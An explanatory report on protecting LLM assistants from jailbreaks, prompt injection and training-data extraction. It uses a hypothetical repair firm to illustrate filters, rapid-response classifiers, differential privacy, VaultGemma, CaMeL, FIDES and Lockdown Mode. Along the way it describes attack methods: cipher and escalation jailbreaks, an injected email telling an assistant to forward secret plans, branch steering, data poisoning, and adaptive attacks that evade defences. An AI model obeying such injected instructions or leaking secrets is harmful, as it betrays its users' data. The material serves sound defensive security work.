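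These worst-case results imply that some attack can get past a filter, but not that an attacker can find it easily or that it will work on a particular model. Antivirus programs stop many viruses even though none can recognise every possible one. A filter can also reject anything it can't interpret, if the operator accepts losing some useful answers. Weaker models may also be unable to use the code, as Alpaca 7B was when researchers asked it to disguise its hidden prompts.

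The results also don't apply to protections that work without judging meaning, such as keeping Harrow's price list out of a visitor's context. *LLM Censorship* concludes that developers should treat the problem as one of computer security instead of trying to build ever better classifiers.

### Repairs that covered new variants

The strongest evidence that a repair can generalise comes from an experiment on jailbreaks. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) assumed that a developer can't prevent every jailbreak but can recognise successful ones afterwards. The researchers tested six kinds of jailbreak, such as writing the request in a cipher or gradually leading the conversation towards a forbidden subject. They took one successful example of each, had a language model write many imitations, and trained a classifier on the imitations and ordinary requests. The classifier then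 screened prompts for three chat models, including GPT-4o.

The success rate of further attacks of the same kinds fell by more than 99.58%. For variants that hadn't appeared in the examples, such as Morse code in place of a simpler cipher, it fell by 93.6%. The classifier blocked hardly any more ordinary requests than before.

Peng and colleagues also tested a filter that searched for text patterns, which is closer to OpenAI's repeated-word filter. It worked well on the original kinds of attack but lost much more of its effectiveness on the new variants. How a developer uses an example of an attack can therefore matter as much as how quickly the developer responds. Generating more imitations of each attack greatly improved the classifier, while using a more capable model to write them helped only modestly.

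No one in the experiment studied the new classifier and tried to beat it. A year later, Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to 12 published defences, including four filters, and got past each one in most attempts. Their results suggest that a 15-fold improvement against prepared variants could shrink against a determined attacker, but they don't refute rapid response, because those defences stayed fixed while the attacks improved.

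Rapid response also needs a first example of an attack for the developer to imitate. A developer can find a jailbreak by reviewing the harmful answer, but a successful data theft may leave only a normal-looking answer and a request to a web address, so it may go unnoticed.

OpenAI has since trained GPT-5.6 on attacks from its own automated attacker, GPT-Red, which can supply examples before criminals do. The training worked much better against familiar attacks than unfamiliar ones.

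Even with the best figure, the protection depends on how many attempts the attacker can make. OpenAI reported that 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections worked on GPT-5.6. If every attempt had an independent 0.05% chance, an attacker would have a 39% chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts. A 0.05% success rate is therefore good protection against someone who can send the finance manager three emails before she becomes suspicious, but much weaker protection against someone who can send one email to each of 1,000 companies that use the same assistant.

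### What makes a repair general

A repair is more likely to stop unfamiliar attacks if it removes something they all need. Someone who times a shared cache needs the cache to respond to another customer's requests, so separating the caches works whatever text the attacker sends. The model that Hu and colleagues trained without the postcodes had none for a cleverer method to recover. But OpenAI's first repeated-word filter blocked only the repetition of a single token, which the attack turned out not to need. When a developer announces a repair, Harrow could ask which step of the attack no longer works, and whether an attacker could do without that step.

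A repair is also more likely to cover the next attack if ordinary software enforces the rule and the rule depends on something software can check. For example, a program can look up whether a web address was in an index before the conversation began, and nothing in a hostile email can change the answer. But deciding whether the email is trying to deceive the reader takes judgement, which the attacker can influence.

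A checkable rule still guarantees only what it states. If software limits each refund to £50, a customer can't persuade the assistant to give a £500 refund, but might persuade it to give ten refunds of £50. OpenAI's index has the same weakness, because the address ChatGPT chooses can still reveal a secret.

The rule then has to cover every way data can leave the product. OpenAI's first check on image addresses was missing from its iPhone app. By March 2026, OpenAI was applying its newer check to browsing and bookmarks in Atlas, and to searches and browsing in deep research. Apps that ChatGPT builds ran in a sandbox that asked the user before allowing unexpected communications. Six months later, Check Point reported that email could still move between accounts through the shared software store, without going to an outside address.

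A developer also can't apply its rules to routes that its customers build, such as Harrow's repair notes. Harrow needs its own limit on what the assistant can write in those notes, however carefully the developer checks web addresses.

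## Protections that do not depend on knowing the attack

Harrow can prevent some leaks without predicting how an attacker would cause them. The most reliable way is to keep the secret from the model. If Harrow fine-tunes the model on tickets without key-safe codes, no prompt can make it recite one, and it will learn the firm's tone just as well.

### Keeping secrets out

Removing every secret from the training text is hard. A program can find four digits after the words "key safe", but it might miss a code that a customer describes only as the year her son was born.

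Harrow can also limit what enters the context. If the assistant can search only the last 30 days of email, an attacker can't use it to steal last year's depot plans. Keeping passwords out of the prompt protects the passwords, but if the software around the model logs in to the repair system, an attacker who controls the assistant can still use that system through it. The login should therefore allow only what the assistant needs to do, such as adding a note to a job.

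Removing duplicates from the training data also helps. In 2022 tests by Carlini, Lee and colleagues, it reduced memorisation threefold, but this reduction didn't extend to the most repeated passages.

Even perfect deduplication leaves one copy of each passage, and one copy can be enough for an attacker to extract it. Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine found this with passages that occurred only once in The Pile.

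Deduplication also compares wording, so it can miss a repeated fact. A customer whose boiler keeps failing might have ten tickets with the same key-safe code but otherwise different text. Deduplication keeps all ten in the training data because none is a copy of another.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much a model can depend on any one training record. Let *D* and *D′* be two data sets that differ in one record, such as Harrow's tickets with and without one customer's. Let *M* be a training procedure that includes some randomness, so that it can produce different models from the same data. The procedure is differentially private if, for every such pair of data sets and every set *S* of possible models,

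P[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*^ε P[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*] + δ.

A smaller ε (epsilon) gives a stricter limit, and δ (delta) is a small allowance for outcomes that exceed it.

*S* can be the set of all models from which a particular attack would extract the key-safe code. The attack might succeed by luck against a model that never saw the ticket. Training on the ticket can raise that chance to at most *e*^ε times its original value, plus δ. This bound holds for every attack, including those nobody has invented.

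If ε is 2 and δ is negligible, the multiplier is *e*², or about 7.4. An output with a one-in-a-million chance without the ticket has at most a 7.4-in-a-million chance with it. A four-digit code is easier to guess, so the chance of it appearing in the output could rise from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 1,350.

The limit weakens quickly when several records contain the same secret. Removing one of the customer's tickets from the data set can change the probability by a factor of up to *e*², so removing all ten can change it by a factor of up to *e*²⁰, or about 485 million.

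| Records containing the secret | Largest multiplier at ε = 2 | Limit for a one-in-a-million output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 | 7.4 in a million |
| 2 | 55 | 55 in a million |
| 3 | 403 | 403 in a million |
| 5 | 22,026 | 2.2% |
| 7 | 1.2 million | None |
| 10 | 485 million | None |

With seven or more records, the formula's upper bound on the probability exceeds 100%, so it guarantees no protection, though the secret might still be safe in practice.

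Developers usually achieve differential privacy by changing how they update the weights:

1. For each training example in a batch, the program calculates the gradient, which shows how to adjust the weights to lower the loss on that example.
2. It clips the gradient, shrinking it if it exceeds a fixed length, so that no example can have more than a limited effect.
3. It adds up the clipped gradients, adds random noise, and uses the average to update the weights.

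The noise makes it hard to tell whether any one example was in the batch. Every update reveals a little more about the data, so a separate calculation adds up the effect of all the updates to give the final ε and δ.

### VaultGemma

*VaultGemma* (2025) describes a 1-billion-parameter model that Google trained with differential privacy from the start. Training took 100,000 updates, each using about 518,000 sequences of text. Large batches help because they spread the same amount of noise over more examples.

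VaultGemma's guarantee is ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens, not for each document or person. A long document fills several sequences, and Google included some documents up to seven times to give certain sources more weight. The guarantee treats each repeated sequence as a separate record. As the table shows, it may put no useful limit on leakage of a secret that appears in seven sequences, even if the secret came from one web page.

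Google tested VaultGemma for memorisation by running the true-beginning test on about a million training samples. It found no exact matches and no near-matches differing by up to 10%. Every earlier Gemma model without differential privacy had detectable memorisation. VaultGemma used the older Gemma 2 training recipe, so improvements in later recipes can't explain the result.

VaultGemma's privacy protection came with considerably weaker performance. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, it scored 11.2%, compared with 39.8% for Gemma 3 1B. On HellaSwag, which asks a model to choose a sensible continuation, it scored 39.1%, compared with 61.0% for Gemma 3 and 47.9% for a version of GPT-2. Google says VaultGemma performs similarly to ordinary models from about five years earlier. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) reports that VaultGemma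 scored 39.5% for factual accuracy on science topics, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3. The difference in training recipes may explain some of these gaps.

A developer can use differential privacy for fine-tuning alone, which takes far less computing than using it for all of training. This would protect Harrow's tickets but not the web text that the original model had already memorised.

### An attack that claims to bypass differential privacy

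In *Loss Landscape Poisoning*, Al Mamun, Doan and colleagues (2026) claim to have extracted a secret despite differential privacy. Their attacker knows the wording around the secret, such as a sentence giving a person's Social Security number, and adds training records with the same sentence but the wrong numbers.

In the strongest version of the attack, the attacker also alters the training to make the wrong numbers less likely. Ordinary training on the true record makes the right number more likely, and together the two effects make the model memorise it. In a test with one Social Security number, the probability that GPT-2 Small would output it rose from 7% to 92%. When the attacker could only add records, 54 to 100 of 100 secrets reached a probability above 50%, depending on the model.

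Clipping and noise stopped the model from outputting the number, so the researchers tried to identify it from the model's loss. Their program compares the loss on each candidate number with the loss on slightly altered versions of it. If the model has memorised a number, changing a digit should raise the loss sharply. The program ranks the candidates by the size of this increase.

The true number ranked first in two runs, but neither had a privacy guarantee (the paper lists ε as infinite for both). At ε = 500, the number was only in the top 50, and that guarantee is also meaningless because *e*⁵⁰⁰ has more than 200 digits. At ε = 10, the strictest setting tested, it was in the top 100, but its score was below the average for the other candidates, so the program had not singled it out.

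The attack therefore doesn't break differential privacy. It succeeded only when the training added too little noise to give a meaningful guarantee. Differential privacy limits each record's influence on the weights. The losses around a secret are calculated from the weights, so the limit covers their pattern too, although Al Mamun and colleagues argue that it doesn't. The guarantee also applies to every possible data set, including one that contains an attacker's records.

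The experiment shows how a developer could mislead customers about privacy. At ε = 10, the model's average loss on unseen text was 4.81, compared with 0.71 in the run with the least noise. A developer might reduce the noise to get a usable model and still advertise "differentially private training". Harrow should ask for the values of ε and δ, and ask what counts as one record. The results come from one secret in one small model. *VaultGemma* also suggests that much larger batches can make stronger privacy more practical.

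### CaMeL

Differential privacy can't protect the email about closing a depot, because the assistant has to use the email to answer the finance manager's questions. Protection has to come from rules about where the information can go.

Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues proposed one such design, CaMeL, in 2025. It uses one model to plan the work and another to read untrusted text. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains how CaMeL handles a request.

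The finance manager might ask the assistant to summarize this week's depot emails and send the summary to the managing director. One of those emails might come from an attacker and contain an instruction to forward the depot plans to an outside address.

1. The planning model sees her request and a description of the available tools, but none of the emails. It writes a short program to find the emails, summarise them and send the summary to the managing director.
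2. Ordinary software runs the program. It fetches the emails, including the attacker's, and stores them where the planning model can't read them.
3. The second model reads the emails and writes the summary. The attacker's instructions might fool it, but it has no tools and can't send anything.
4. The software keeps a record that the summary came from the emails. Before sending it, the software can check a policy, such as whether the managing director is allowed to read them.
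5. The software sends the summary to the managing director.

The attacker gets nothing because the program contains no step that sends anything to him. He might still have changed the summary, for example by causing the second model to leave out a depot.

A policy on who may receive data becomes essential if an email supplies part of the action. For example, a user might ask the assistant to send her plans to the surveyor who emailed this morning. The program has to take the address from an email, which the attacker may have written. Sending the plans is still what she asked for, so only a rule about who may receive them would stop the theft.

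### How well CaMeL works

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on a version of AgentDojo in which a coordinating agent divides each task among several specialists. They ran CaMeL in each agent without any policies, so the results measure only the effect of separating planning from untrusted text. The evaluation isn't fully independent, because Shumailov worked on both it and CaMeL. The table shows how often the 949 attacks succeeded against each model.

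| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In every attack that got past CaMeL, the coordinating agent included text from an untrusted source in a message to another agent, which treated the whole message as a request from its user. Multi-CaMeL, the researchers' extension, sends untrusted text separately and doesn't show it to the second agent's planning model.

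CaMeL also made agents less useful. On AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks, it reduced the share of tasks completed by an average of 21.6 percentage points across the five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest. Multi-CaMeL lowered the share by another 3.2 points on average. Most failures occurred because CaMeL sets the plan before it reads the data. If an email shows that the assistant needs to check another file, an ordinary agent can add that step, but CaMeL can't unless the plan already allows for it.

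Policies can further reduce task success. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) report in *The LLMbda Calculus* that turning on CaMeL's policies halved its success on AgentDojo's banking tasks.

Even with policies, some leaks remain:

- An attacker may be able to choose between steps that are already in the plan, which researchers call branch steering. If the program sends one file when an email says a visit is urgent and another when it doesn't, the attacker can decide which file goes out. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) shows that fake buttons can do this to agents that operate a computer screen. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) proposes limiting in advance what each branch may do.
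- CaMeL can miss information revealed by a step that doesn't run. Imagine a program that starts with a marker set to "closing" and changes it to "open" unless the depot is due to close. If the marker doesn't change, it reveals the secret, but CaMeL may still treat it as public.
- CaMeL retries a program after a failure. Whether a policy blocked an attempt can depend on a secret, so an attacker who can observe repeated attempts might learn the secret one bit at a time. Multi-CaMeL doesn't retry, so it avoids this leak.

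Garby and colleagues identified the second and third of these leaks. A developer could fix both by improving the software around the model. Branch steering is harder to remove, because a useful assistant often has to act differently depending on what an email says.

### Microsoft's information-flow labels

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft design that labels information as the assistant uses it. One label lists who may read the information, and another marks whether it came from a trusted source.

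When the assistant combines information, the labels become stricter. If the finance manager, managing director and lawyer may read one document, and the managing director, lawyer and dispatcher may read another, only the managing director and lawyer may read a summary of both. The summary is untrusted if either document is untrusted.

Software applies two rules before the assistant acts. The first is that untrusted text must not have influenced the choice of an important action, such as making a payment. The second is that information can go only to people allowed to read it, which *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) calls "permitted flow". A hostile email can't change either rule, whatever its wording.

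FIDES lets its planning model choose steps as trusted results arrive, while keeping untrusted text hidden from it. If the planner needs information about the hidden text, it can send a yes-or-no question to a separate model. The answer leaves almost no room for an attacker's instructions. But a policy that let such answers reach outsiders would be risky, since three of them could reveal which of Harrow's eight depots will close.

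In Costa and colleagues' tests with GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES without its rules. With the rules on, none succeeded against either, after the team excluded cases it judged harmless or wrongly scored. FIDES's advantage is that it can complete more tasks than the ordinary agent under the rules, though it did so in only three of the four settings. The table shows the share of tasks completed without attacks.

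| AgentDojo setting | Ordinary agent, no rules | Ordinary agent, with rules | FIDES, with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

A stronger model, OpenAI's o1, used FIDES better and completed 68% of the travel tasks. But many of the banking tasks require the assistant to follow instructions in a file, which the rules are meant to prevent, so a better model can't complete those tasks without breaking the rules.

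The test also gave FIDES information that a real company wouldn't have. The team marked data as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it. Harrow doesn't know where an attacker will put instructions, so it would have to mark everything an outsider can write as untrusted. That would probably block more of its ordinary work.

FIDES also doesn't cover everything an observer could learn. An attacker might infer a secret from the order of the assistant's actions, and Costa and colleagues explicitly exclude leaks through timing and packet sizes.

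### Lockdown Mode

OpenAI's Lockdown Mode takes a simpler approach and limits the tools ChatGPT can use to contact the outside world. OpenAI announced it on February 13, 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Introduces New Safeguards in ChatGPT to Prevent AI Prompt Injection* (2026). Help Net Security's *ChatGPT gets new security feature to fight prompt injection attacks* says the mode disables certain tools "deterministically", so the restriction doesn't depend on whether the model recognises an attack.

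The mode removes a route for leaks, as separate caches do, while OpenAI's public-address rule only narrows one. OpenAI says the mode reduces the risk of data theft but limits many tools and sacrifices some useful features. The company doesn't promise that nothing can get out.

Harrow could build a similar setting for its finance manager. While she worked on the depot closure, the assistant could read her email but couldn't browse the web, send messages or write job notes. She would have to send the summary herself, which seems a minor inconvenience for a few sensitive weeks, though she probably wouldn't want to work that way all year.

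### Guarantees and tests

Tests show only how a system handles the attacks tried against it. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.5 without CaMeL resisted all 949 attacks. Statistically, its failure rate on attacks like those in the benchmark could still be as high as 0.4%, and the researchers warn that stronger attacks might succeed. No attack succeeded against Multi-CaMeL either, but its design gives a reason to expect other attacks to fail if they depend on adding a step to the plan.

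A guarantee can still fail if the software doesn't match the assumptions behind it, as with the gaps in CaMeL's tracking. Tests can reveal such errors. For example, if an attack extracted secrets from single sequences of VaultGemma's training text far more often than ε = 2 allows, the training or the privacy calculation would have to contain a mistake.

Garby and colleagues reduced this risk by having a computer check proofs about the program that runs their own agent. Attacks still succeeded in two of 1,296 attacked runs on AgentDojo's banking tasks. Proofs about information flow can't rule out every attack, because an attacker may achieve a goal through a flow that the policy allows.

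The difference between tests and guarantees matters under EU data protection law, which doesn't apply to anonymous information. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, says in its Opinion 28/2024 that a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting that data is insignificant. The assessment has to consider the methods someone is reasonably likely to use.

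An undiscovered attack can undermine a developer's claim that its model is anonymous. On July 10, 2023, the day before Nasr and colleagues noticed the repeated-word behaviour, a developer in OpenAI's position could have run the usual tests on ChatGPT and found very little memorised text. If the developer had then claimed that the model was anonymous, the repeated-word attack would have disproved the claim, even if the model hadn't changed.

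Several other people came across the same behaviour within weeks, so the developer would have a weak argument that nobody was reasonably likely to use a method nobody knew. A claim of anonymity based on tests should therefore include a date, and the developer should test again when a new attack appears. If the model's weights are public, however, a new test can't protect people whose data is in copies already downloaded.

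Differential privacy offers longer-lasting but narrower protection. VaultGemma's guarantee limits every future attack on a phone number that appears in only one training sequence, but it gives no useful limit if the number appears in ten. To protect each person equally, a developer would have to treat everything about that person as one record, which is very hard with trillions of tokens of web text.

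Harrow knows which customer each ticket belongs to, so it could apply the limit per customer instead of per ticket. The customer with ten tickets would then have the same guarantee as everyone else. The noise would probably degrade Harrow's model more than it degraded VaultGemma, because Google spread the noise over half a million sequences in each update, while Harrow has only 40,000 tickets in total.
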